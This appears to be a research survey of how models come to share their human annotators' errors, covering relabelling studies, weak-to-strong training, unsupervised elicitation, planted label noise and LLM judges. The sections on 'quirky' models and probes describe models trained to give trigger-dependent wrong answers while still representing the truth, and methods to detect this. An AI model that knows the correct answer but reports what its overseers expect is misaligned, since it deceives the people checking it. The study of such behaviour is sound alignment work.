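A supporter of the third view might suggest that classifiers and annotators both name the most prominent object, which probably explains some of the result. But *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old label usually reflects the search query and often doesn't name the most prominent object.

Among the same classifiers, the better ones learned more of the annotators' habits but also corrected more of their mistakes. Beyer and colleagues examined images where a classifier and the old label disagreed and only one of them was valid. Early classifiers were usually wrong on these images, but recent ones were right more often than the old labels.

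The new labels still contain any errors that the original annotators shared with all six models, because Beyer and colleagues kept the old label without having anyone check it when all six models agreed with it. This was the case for about half the images. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) adds that using older models to decide which images to relabel may have biased the results in favour of similar models.

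Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel the whole test set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images had more than one valid label. Relabelling raised the measured accuracy of classifiers trained in the usual way by up to 1.2%, and that of large language models that accept images by 5% to 6%. One would expect this if the ordinary classifiers had learned ImageNet's labelling habits and the language models had not. However, the annotators could see model predictions as they worked, including language models' predictions in a later round of checks, and Volkov and colleagues warn that the predictions may have influenced the labels.

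Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller reported in 2021 that larger networks could lose their lead over smaller ones on mislabeled test images once the labels were corrected. A network can match a wrong label only by making the same error, so a network that has learned more of the errors will do worse after the correction. These images are a small, selected part of the test set, and a larger network can fall behind on them and still be more accurate overall.

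### Why the trends differ

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different conditions. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet see very many labels from the same process that produced the test labels. Burns and colleagues trained their students on much less data, for one to five passes. The earlier calculation in bits showed that learning a quirk is worthwhile only once a model has seen enough examples of it.

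The quirks also differ in how much they reduce accuracy. A classifier that learns which of several valid labels ImageNet's creators preferred loses no accuracy and can keep getting better at recognising objects. On a two-option task with one correct answer, every error a student copies makes it less accurate. An increase in imitation is therefore easier to miss on ImageNet, where accuracy and agreement can rise together.

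Human supervisors may also be easier for a model to predict than small models are. Burns and colleagues note that large language models learn to predict people during pretraining but get no comparable practice at predicting small models, so a student that has trouble copying a small model's errors might easily copy human ones. They warn that this could make their results too optimistic, and that human-written pretraining text may have directly taught the students many of the tested skills. They suggest checking whether the results hold when young schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models.

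Later experiments have mostly kept a model as the supervisor and improved its labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on some correct labels to predict when a weaker model's labels are reliable, then trains the student only on the labels the network predicts are reliable. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, these students did about as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter that kept the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but it helped only when the labels were very inaccurate.

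The result suggests that much of the damage from weak supervision comes from wrong labels that a filter can learn to recognise. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to show that some error is unavoidable without extra information, whether developers train directly on weak labels or have a model refine them first. The filter in *Trust Functions* gets its extra information from correct labels, which developers would have to obtain from tasks that people can still check.

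## Experiments that change the labels or examine the model's internals

The errors a model shares with its annotators can include both errors it learned from their labels and errors it would have made anyway. Researchers can separate the two by changing the labels and checking whether the model's errors change too. They can also examine the internals of a model that gives the annotators' wrong answer to see whether it still represents the correct one.

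### Training the same model on correct labels

Suppose a model trained on annotators' labels repeats 130 of their 200 errors on new items, so s is 65%. Researchers then train a fresh copy of the model in the same way on the same training items, but with correct labels. If this copy repeats 120 of the annotators' errors, or 60%, the human labels can account for only five percentage points. The rest must come from something both copies share, such as misleading items or misconceptions from pretraining text. This control works even for mistakes that nearly everyone makes, whereas a comparison with new annotators can't trace the source of those mistakes.

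A difference of ten errors could also be due to chance. Suppose both copies repeat 105 of the errors, the first alone repeats another 25, and the second alone repeats another 15. If the labels made no difference, the 40 errors that only one copy repeats would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 3. A split of 25 to 15 is therefore weak evidence that the labels matter. Results also vary between training runs, so researchers need several runs with each set of labels.

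Once researchers have found a difference, two more tests help explain it. Testing the model before it trains on any labels shows whether the human labels added errors or failed to remove existing ones. Training another copy on correct labels mixed with as many random errors as the annotators made shows how much harm noise alone causes. The table gives two possible sets of results. In both, the model trained on the annotators' labels has an s of 65%.

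| Training labels | Annotators' errors repeated, if the items are misleading | Annotators' errors repeated, if the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 126 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Correct | 120 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Correct, apart from random errors | 122 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Annotators' | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

In the last column, training on the annotators' labels raised the model's errors from 90 to 130, which is 70 more than it made after training on correct labels. Random errors account for 10 of those 70, and the other 60 depend on which items the annotators mislabelled.

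The ceiling model in the weak-to-strong experiments is a version of this control, but the labels it was compared with came from a small model rather than people. The comparisons below that use people's labels are less complete.

### Training on wrong answers

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues write in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that human labels can lead models to imitate human mistakes. They cite an experiment from Wang, Yue and Chen's *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) as evidence, but it supports a weaker claim.

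Wang and colleagues trained models on 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, from educational and quiz websites. Roughly half the answers were wrong. Language models had extracted and refined the answers, so the mistakes were not purely human. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model, averaged 37.4% on six mathematics benchmarks before this training and 20.2% after it. The model averaged 36.8% when trained instead on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions.

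Because the questions were the same, this is close to a matched comparison of accuracy. It does not show that the model copied particular mistakes, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the model's wrong answers with those in the training data. Errors in the training data probably explain only part of the loss, since training on this kind of answer seems to have harmed the model even when the answers were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 85.4% to 70.8% when it trained on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct.

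Wang and colleagues also trained the model to critique the flawed answers, using example critiques from GPT-4o. The model then averaged 48.6%, so the wrong answers did harm only when the model was trained to reproduce them.

### Labels that the model generates itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared training on human or correct labels with training on labels that a pretrained model had produced itself. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels that fit together well according to the model. It gives each possible set of labels a score:

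score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, ICM takes each item in turn, shows the model all the other items with their current labels, and records the probability the model gives to that item's label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is high when the labels follow a rule the model can recognise, but it is also high when every item has the same label. The score therefore subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. The number α sets the balance between mutual predictability and this penalty.

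The search starts with about eight randomly labelled items. At each step, it picks an item, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. It can return to earlier items, so it can correct bad starting labels. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the final labels.

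| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on human labels | Trained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Telling true claims from common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |

No row has all three results, so we can't tell from any of them how much worse a model does when trained on human labels instead of correct ones. In the third row, "accuracy" means agreement with the majority of four people, while each training label came from one person. A model trained on its own labels therefore predicted the majority's choice slightly better than a model trained on individual people's choices. This could be because its own labels contained less random error, even if it shared all of the majority's common mistakes.

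Wen and colleagues used all three kinds of label on one further task, in which the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right on 60% of the test pairs, and the model was right on about 80% with either correct labels or its own. It did worse when its prompt contained human-labelled examples, but there were only 48 of these, and their labels were right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Labels that poor would limit a model even if the annotators had no consistent habits for it to learn.

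The result on misconceptions partly answers the objection that a pretrained model's labels might reflect "what most people would say" instead of what is true. The labels that were most coherent to the model were mostly the true ones. However, the questions and answers may have been in its pretraining data, which Wen and colleagues could not check because the data is not public.

They also compared ICM's labels with labels that had the same accuracy but random errors. The model did substantially better with ICM's labels. Its own predictable errors therefore did less harm than random ones, whereas earlier experiments had found that human errors usually do more. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task. If so, the model would have made many of the errors in those labels anyway, and training on them adds little new. The harm an error does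 depends on the model's existing understanding as well as on whether the error is predictable.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods theoretically. A more coherent set of behaviours has a shorter description when the pretrained model is used as the code. Choosing the most coherent labels therefore resembles choosing the simplest rule, with the pretrained model defining what counts as simple. The paper proves that self-improvement works when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well. By the same reasoning, a misconception built into the pretrained model would count as simple, so ICM could reinforce it.

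ICM cannot find a rule that the model has no reason to consider. Wen and colleagues tested this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun and labeling pairs of poems accordingly. ICM did no better than guessing. This failure suggests that ICM could also help show whether a model learned an odd preference from annotators. A model trained on labels it generated with ICM should lack the preference, so if a model trained on the annotators' labels shows it, the preference probably came from the annotators.

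### Recognising the annotator

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, had already tested whether a model uses information about the annotators who wrote its training data. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on each of three datasets. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions. Annotators wrote the sentences or questions in these datasets themselves, so the experiments concern writing habits, not labelling mistakes.

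When Geva and colleagues added a code identifying the annotator to each example, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA (not a statistically significant rise), and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. This shows that knowing the annotator helps a model predict the answer, but not that a model without the code works out who the annotator is.

They next trained the model to name the annotator from the text alone, choosing among the five most productive annotators and "other". It recognised the CommonsenseQA annotators well, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. F1 combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that annotator, and a perfect score is 1. On MNLI, the scores were below 0.5. The text therefore often contains the information needed to identify the annotator, but a model trained to answer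 the questions might not use it.

In the third test, Geva and colleagues checked whether the model actually depended on the annotators. They trained it without any examples from certain annotators, tested it on those annotators' examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, average accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of annotators tested. The results for the other two collections were mixed.

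A fall in accuracy might only mean that the annotators missing from the training data wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one annotator's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size the same. If that annotator's questions were just hard, adding a few of them should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the annotator's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI it barely changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the variation there.

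Comparing agreement with accuracy would not reveal any of this. If the labels are correct, a model that uses an annotator's writing habits to choose the right answer gains equally on both scores. But what it has learned about the annotators will not help it with questions written by anyone else.

The same tests could apply to labelling errors. Researchers could train a model on one group's labels and see whether it repeats that group's mistakes more often than another group's mistakes on the same items. They could then add a few of the second group's labels to the training data and see whether the model starts to repeat the second group's mistakes too.

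### Planting errors in the labels

When researchers add errors to the labels, they know exactly which pattern a model could have learned. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, after changing the labels of 30% of the cats to "object". Only 3% of all the labels were wrong, and no label identified an animal as a cat. The network still classified roughly 30% of the cats in new photographs as objects, and it made few extra mistakes on other animals.

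This network reproduced the proportions in its training data. If it had chosen the most likely label for each photograph, it would have called every cat an animal, since 70% of the cats had that label. In another version of the experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of one class that carried the wrong label from 0% to 100%. The network's error rate on that class rose roughly in step with that share, instead of jumping when the wrong label became more common than the correct one.

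Such a network is a real example of a model that imitates its annotators' carelessness but agrees with them less often than it is right. If annotators mislabelled 30% of new cats at random, the network would be right on 70% of them but agree with the annotators on only 58%. The matched-training control would show that the network's errors came from its training labels, because a network trained on correct labels would make far fewer mistakes on cats.

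Nakkiran and Bansal propose a general rule for networks that fit every training label. The rule covers any grouping of items that the network could learn if trained on it directly, such as cats and non-cats. Within each group, the network should give each answer about as often as the training labels did. They prove this conjecture only for a simple classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example.

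The effect disappeared in a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs, and in a network that stopped training before it had fitted the wrong labels. Combining many networks by majority vote also brought the answers closer to the most likely label. These results help explain why the networks trained by Rolnick and colleagues worked well despite so many random labels. The same image appeared with conflicting labels, so those networks could not have fitted them all.

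Nakkiran and Bansal also found that two networks of the same kind, trained on separate samples of the same data, agreed with each other about as often as each was right. With two options and equal accuracy, this means that each network makes about half of the other's errors. When Nakkiran and Bansal examined individual images, they did not find a neat division between images that every network got right and images on which the networks guessed, although such a division would produce the same rate of agreement.

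### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a particular systematic error when it contained "Bob". For addition problems, for example, the "Bob" rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. For judging whether a review was favourable, the rule was to look for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones. They trained a separate quirky model for each combination of eight pretrained models and 12 sets of questions.

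Mallen and colleagues found two of Bob's errors difficult to train into the models, even though each followed a simple rule. In one set, Bob accepted anyone with the right first name as the author of a book, and in another he took the largest city in a region to be its capital. An error that is predictable in principle may therefore still be hard for a particular model to learn.

Mallen and colleagues then used probes to find out whether the models still represented the correct answer when they answered as Bob. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an answer from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. They trained the probes on prompts that contained Alice and tested them on prompts that contained Bob.

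This test shows whether the probe learned to read the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. These are the same when Alice is in the prompt, so a probe that reads either one fits the training data, but they differ when Bob is in the prompt. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator, but here researchers can see which kind of probe training produced.

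In the models' middle layers, the probes mostly still predicted the correct answer. In later layers, some predicted the model's output. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful contexts. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, the best method scored 0.79. That is about 75% of the way from 0.53, the score of probes trained on Bob's labels, to 0.87, the score of probes trained on correct answers.

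### What a model represents and what it outputs

An agreement rate measures only a model's outputs. A quirky model that repeats nearly all of Bob's errors has a very high s whether or not its activations contain the correct answers. If they do, developers who want to fix the model may be able to read the answers with a probe or train the model to report them. Otherwise, they would have to teach the model something new.

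This complicates the question of whether a model has learned the task or learned to predict its annotators, because a model could work out the correct answer and then give the one its annotators would give. The matched-training control would show that the labels changed the model's answers, but not whether they also changed what it represents.

Quirky models are an easy case in some ways, because Mallen and colleagues gave them correct labels for every kind of question when Alice was in the prompt, and the models could use the name to determine when to answer correctly. A model trained only on ordinary annotators' labels gets no correct labels for the questions those annotators always get wrong. It might represent the truth on these questions because of its pretraining, or it might not represent it at all.

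A probe can also find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can alter the activations along the direction the probe reads and see whether the output changes. Mallen and colleagues found that the effect was largest for probes that used the difference between the average activations for true and false items, and much smaller for probes fitted by logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier.

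Sometimes it may be enough to know that a model is working in an unusual way, without recovering the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. The best version of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. A detector like this might flag some items on which a model gives its annotators' mistaken answer, but only if the model processes those items differently from the ones it gets right.

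### When a probe finds something other than the truth

Like any other classifier, a probe trained on annotators' labels may learn any systematic errors the annotators made. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training a probe on easy questions whose answers people can check, hoping that it works on harder ones, or by using a method that needs no labels.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) examines a model's internals. It adds "yes" to one copy of a statement and "no" to another, and records the model's activations for both. It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two copies opposite and confident scores. Truth should have this property, because a statement and its denial can't both be true. But other features can have it too. If a person mentioned in the prompt agrees with the statement, that person disagrees with its denial, so a direction that tracks the person's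 opinion would satisfy the same conditions.

In the experiments by Mallen and colleagues, CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions. The additional questions made it much worse, even though a method that needs no labels should benefit from using every question, including those that nobody can answer.

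Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data in which some other feature might be more prominent to the model than truth. In one test, a model saw two solutions to a mathematics problem and had to identify the correct one. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer in one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

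The professor's opinion matters most of these features for human labels. A probe that tracks it outputs what a person believes, as a human simulator does. Such a probe would look accurate on ordinary data, where professors are usually right. Canavan and colleagues could detect this only because they had made the professor's answer independent of the correct one.

They found a similar problem with political statements that could be left-wing or right-wing and true or false. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. The only exceptions combined many probes. With online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. They did not test ICM itself, but they did test a related method that needs less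 compute and repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels.

Some methods also depended on how many of the training items were true. This matters for finding rare errors, because nearly all the available examples may be correct. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether the probes could pick out malicious ones. No method trained on these sequences scored above 0.75 AUROC. A probe trained instead on simple number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

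High confidence also does not show that a probe has found the truth. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical claims with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. A good method should have given the value judgements intermediate scores. All the methods except the versions trained with correct answers scored them about as confidently as the mathematical claims.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people most need these methods when they have no correct answers to check them against. The matched-training control has the same limit, because it needs correct labels both to train the second copy and to identify the annotators' errors.

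## When the ground truth is wrong or missing

To measure which errors a model shares with its annotators, researchers have to know which labels are wrong. They usually rely on reference labels, which come from a more careful process than ordinary annotation but still contain mistakes. Volkov and colleagues, for instance, found that about 12% of ImageNet's original test labels were wrong. For many tasks, nobody has recorded a correct answer, and researchers have only several annotators' labels.

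### Mistakes in the reference labels

Suppose a model answers all 1,000 items on a two-option task correctly. The annotators get 40 of them wrong, and the reference labels are wrong on a different 50. Anyone who trusts the reference will misread those 50 items:

| Items | Who is right | What the reference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 910 | Model, annotators and reference | Model and annotators are both right |
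| 40 | Model and reference | The model corrects an annotator error |
| 50 | Model and annotators | The model repeats an annotator error |

The model's measured accuracy is 95%, and it agrees with the annotators on 96% of items. The annotators appear to have made 90 errors and the model appears to repeat 50 of them, so s is 56%. Agreement is also higher than the annotators' measured accuracy of 91%, and κ is about 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the opening classifier. All these figures suggest imitation, even though the model has made no errors.

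For a perfect model, agreement minus measured accuracy equals the reference's error rate minus the annotators' error rate, which here is 5% − 4% = 1%. A perfect model will therefore look as if it copies its annotators whenever the reference is less accurate than they are, which could easily happen when the annotators are experts or the reference comes from an automatic process.

Reference errors can also hide imitation. Suppose the annotators get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, 80 because of a common misconception and 20 at random. The people who wrote the reference were more careful but held the same misconception, so they made the same 80 errors and no others. A model that has learned the misconception repeats those 80 errors and gets everything else right. Its true accuracy is 92%, it agrees with the annotators on 98% of items, and it repeats 80% of their errors. Measured against the reference,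 the model appears to be 100% accurate, and the annotators appear to have made only 20 errors, none of which the model repeats.

Researchers can catch the first problem by re-examining every item on which the annotators and the reference differ. In the first example, a careful check of those 90 items would bring s down from 56% to zero. Researchers should not re-examine only the 50 items on which the model sided with the annotators, because that check can lower s but never raise it. Catching the second problem also requires re-examining a sample of the items on which the annotators and the reference agree, using people who don't share the misconception.

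### How many errors a test needs

Only the items that annotators get wrong provide information about s. If annotators are wrong 10% of the time, a test of 500 items contains about 50 of their errors. If the model repeats 30 of these, the estimate of s is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. Because this interval includes 50%, the model might repeat more or fewer than half of the errors, so on a two-option task its true agreement rate could be above or below its accuracy.

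Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 370 annotator errors. That means 3,700 items if annotators are wrong 10% of the time, and more than 18,000 if they are wrong 2% of the time. These figures assume that each error is independent evidence. If 25 of the 50 errors come from one misread rule in the guidelines, the model will probably repeat nearly all 25 or hardly any, so the test is closer to one with 26 errors.

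Collecting careful answers only for items on which two annotators disagree would save money, but it would make s look too low. On a two-option task, one of the two must be wrong on every such item, and these errors are mostly random. The method misses the mistakes that both annotators make, which are the ones a model is most likely to learn.

A larger test also doesn't correct mistakes in the reference. Suppose the annotators make 40 real errors in 500 items and the model repeats 20 of them, so the true s is 50%. If the reference is wrong on another 10 items that the model and the annotators both get right, the annotators appear to have made 50 errors and the model appears to repeat 30. Reference errors on only 2% of items have raised s to 60%, and the same error rates would give the same result in a test of 50,000 items.

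### Estimating the truth from several annotators

When several people have labelled each item, researchers can estimate the correct answers by working out how reliable each person is. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 to reconcile patient histories taken by different doctors. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) explains the method and applies it to labels of word meaning.

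The method describes each annotator by a table of probabilities: how often they give each answer when a particular answer is correct. It also estimates how common each correct answer is. To judge an item, it takes each possible answer in turn and multiplies that answer's overall frequency by the probability that each annotator would have given the label they gave. In Passonneau and Carpenter's example, two annotators choose A and a third chooses B:

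| | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| How common the answer is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Annotator 1 says A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Annotator 2 says A | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Annotator 3 says B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

B has 89% of the total, so the method chooses B over the majority's label. This happens because B is more common to begin with and the third annotator is more reliable than the other two.

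Nobody knows these probabilities in advance. The calculation starts from a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's habits. It then uses those habits to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. An annotator who favours one answer can still provide useful information, because the method accounts for the bias. If an annotator ignores the item when answering, their labels have no effect on the result.

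Passonneau and Carpenter had up to 25 crowd workers choose the meaning of a word in each sentence. This produced high-confidence labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the correct answer. Suppose five annotators are each 80% accurate, true and false claims are equally common, and all five reject a true claim about a dietary supplement because they share a misconception. Comparing 0.8⁵ with 0.2⁵ gives a 99.9% probability that the claim is false. A sixth annotator with the same misconception would raise that probability further. The method also uses agreement between annotators to estimate their accuracy, so shared errors make the estimate too high.

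Passonneau and Carpenter report that when one of them helped label names in a collection of text, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. These shared errors raised the agreement between the annotators.

If researchers use the estimated answers as their reference, a model that imitates annotators' shared mistakes will still appear to have learned the task, because the method removes many random errors but keeps the mistakes that most annotators make. Tanno and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it assumes that annotators' errors do not depend on the image.

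### Error or ambiguity

On some tasks, people agree so rarely that it is unclear what a consensus label means. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports only 33% agreement among crowd workers who chose among 16 types of relationship between two associated words. Agreement was 86% on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, which had three options. On the word-relationship task, most individuals would look inaccurate against a majority label, but some of their answers may be as defensible as the majority's. A model that sides with such an annotator against the consensus has not necessarily repeated a mistake.

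In the basic version of Chew and colleagues' framework, each item has one correct answer, and any other label is an error. They extend it so that each annotator can have their own stable reading of an item and makes an error only when their label departs from that reading.

They tested both versions on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues could therefore count a label as an error either when it departed from the consensus or when the annotator who gave it later rejected it.

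The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. In the fitted model, a typical annotator's chance of differing rises from about 6% to about 35%. This result partly follows from the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. But the odds that annotators would reject their own label were about a third lower on ambiguous items, so people seem to have chosen a reading and kept to it even when others disagreed.

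Chew and colleagues also offer a way to tell whether annotators disagree because some items confuse everyone or because people have different but stable readings. In the first case, the item should explain most of the variation in whether one annotator accepts another's label. In the second, more of the variation should come from the annotators and from which pairs of them agree. Chew and colleagues conclude that their task is closer to the second case, but their figures are mixed. The variance due to the person judging a label was 1.16, only slightly above the 0.94 due to the item, while the pairing of annotators accounted for 0.23 and the person who wrote the label for 0.02. Four annotators are also too few to say much about people in general, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people who consistently accept each other's labels might share a bad habit.

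Asking annotators to review their own work can expose careless mistakes, but it can't distinguish misconceptions from ambiguity. The annotator who wrongly rejects the claim about vitamin D will reject it again two months later, as confidently as someone defending a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a medical source.

If researchers can make that distinction, they should calculate s separately for the two groups. Suppose annotators depart from the reference on 200 items, and 80 of these have more than one defensible answer. The model gives the annotators' answer on 56 of the 80 ambiguous items and on 36 of the other 120, which are real errors. The overall s is 46%, but it is 70% for the ambiguous items and only 30% for the real errors. The model may have learned how its annotators read ambiguous items, but the 56 answers it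 shares with them there are not mistakes.

### Limits on accuracy without any correct answers

Xu and colleagues show that agreement rates can put limits on accuracy even when nobody knows a single correct answer. Their limit for annotators starts from the fact that two people who are both right must agree. If annotators i and j are right on shares hᵢ and hⱼ of the items, and if knowing that one is right never makes it less likely that the other is, they are both right on at least hᵢ × hⱼ of the items. Their agreement rate gᵢⱼ must be at least as high:

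gᵢⱼ ≥ hᵢhⱼ

With K annotators, there are K² such pairs, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The average of hᵢhⱼ over all of them is the square of the annotators' average accuracy, so

average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs).

This limit still holds when annotators share mistakes, but it is looser because those mistakes raise agreement. The limit could fail if annotators had complementary knowledge, so that one tended to be right where another was wrong.

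Counting each annotator's agreement with themselves also loosens the limit, especially when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore offer an approximate version that leaves out self-agreement. This version is tighter, but it can be too low when annotators differ in accuracy. For example, if one of two annotators is always right and the other is right half the time, they agree on 50% of items. The approximate limit is then √0.50, or about 71%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%.

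As before, the model's agreement with the annotators gives a lower bound on its accuracy, here using their combined label. The bound holds as long as the model corrects that label's errors at least as often as it repeats them.

A model whose lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit is more accurate than the average annotator, provided that:

- Each item has one correct answer.
- Knowing that one annotator is right never makes it less likely that another is right.
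- When the combined label is wrong, the model gives the correct answer at least as often as it repeats the wrong one.
- The test items are independent draws from the kind of items that matter.

Xu and colleagues apply this to SNLI, a test with 10,000 pairs of sentences, for which five annotators chose among the same three relationships as in the study by Chew and colleagues. Different annotators agreed 77.3% of the time on average, so the approximate limit on annotator accuracy is √0.773, or 87.9%. The strict limit also counts each annotator's 100% agreement with themselves, which accounts for five of the 25 pairs of annotators. The average agreement is then 0.8 × 0.773 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.818, and the limit is √0.818, or 90.4%. SemBERT, a language model from 2020, matched the combined labels on 91.9% of items. If all the assumptions hold, it was more accurate than the average annotator.

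Both limits come from a sample, so Xu and colleagues also calculate how confident one can be in the result. With N items, the chance that a measured agreement rate is too high by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²). They divide the gap between the two limits into a margin for each and subtract both chances of error from 1. For SemBERT, the approximate limit leaves a gap of 4 points, which gives a confidence of at least 99.97%. The strict limit leaves a gap of 1.5 points, and the same method then gives only about 70%.

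The assumption about the model's errors is a greater difficulty. On a two-option task, the assumption is that s against the combined label is at most 50%. The proof therefore assumes that the model does not repeat most of the mistakes its annotators share, but a researcher studying imitation wants to find out whether it does. Suppose the combined SNLI labels are 93% accurate, and that where they are wrong, SemBERT repeats the error 60% of the time and gives the correct label 30% of the time. Its accuracy is then 0.919 − 0.07 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 89.8%. This is below the strict limit for annotators, so the method no longer shows that SemBERT is better than the annotators.

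Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people had to find the most common colour or shape in an image. On shapes, a stronger model was right on 17 of the 19 images that the annotators got wrong (89.5%) and a weaker one on 11 (57.9%), but 19 images is a very small sample. The annotators labelled only the 100 test images and the models trained on other images, so the models could not learn the annotators' mistakes. The assumption is much less secure for a model trained on labels from the people it is compared with.

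Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers to check the assumptions. If the combined labels are 93% accurate, a researcher would need about 700 correct answers to find 50 labeling errors, and even 50 errors give only a rough estimate of s.

### LLM judges and agreement between people

An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. Developers often defend one by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. A perfect judge can fail this standard, even though it sounds reasonable when no correct answers exist.

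Suppose human graders make the same mistake on 100 of 1,000 two-option items, and random errors 10% of the time on the other 900. Two graders agree on all of the first group and 82% of the second, or 83.8% overall. The table compares two possible judges with a human grader:

| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with a human grader |
|---|---|---|
| Another human grader | 81% | 83.8% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 81% |
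| Makes the common mistake, otherwise perfect | 90% | 91% |

The perfect judge agrees with people less than they agree with each other, because it never makes the mistake they have in common. A judge that shares their mistake easily passes a test based on agreement with them.

In *AlphaDiana*, a system for comparing AI agents, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a model's agreement with two people to the people's agreement with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol read records of agents' failed attempts and marked which of 17 kinds of error each one contained. The two people did the same for 42 of the records, which gave 714 yes-or-no decisions. Cohen's kappa, here applied to the labels themselves, averaged 0.54 between the model and each person and was 0.47 between the two people. The 95% intervals (0.47 to 0.60 and 0.39 to 0.55) overlap, and Zhou and colleagues claim only that the two levels of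 agreement are comparable.

The average also hides a difference between the two people. The model agreed with one on 84.5% of decisions and with the other on 91.5%, while the people agreed with each other on 86.8%. On a yes-or-no decision, either all three judges agree or one is outvoted, so these figures determine how often each was outvoted: the first person on about 10% of decisions, the second on 3% and the model on 5%. The model scored well partly because the first person was often in the minority. That person may have been careless, or may have noticed errors that the other two missed. All three agreed on the remaining 81% of decisions, and the comparison cannot show whether they were right.

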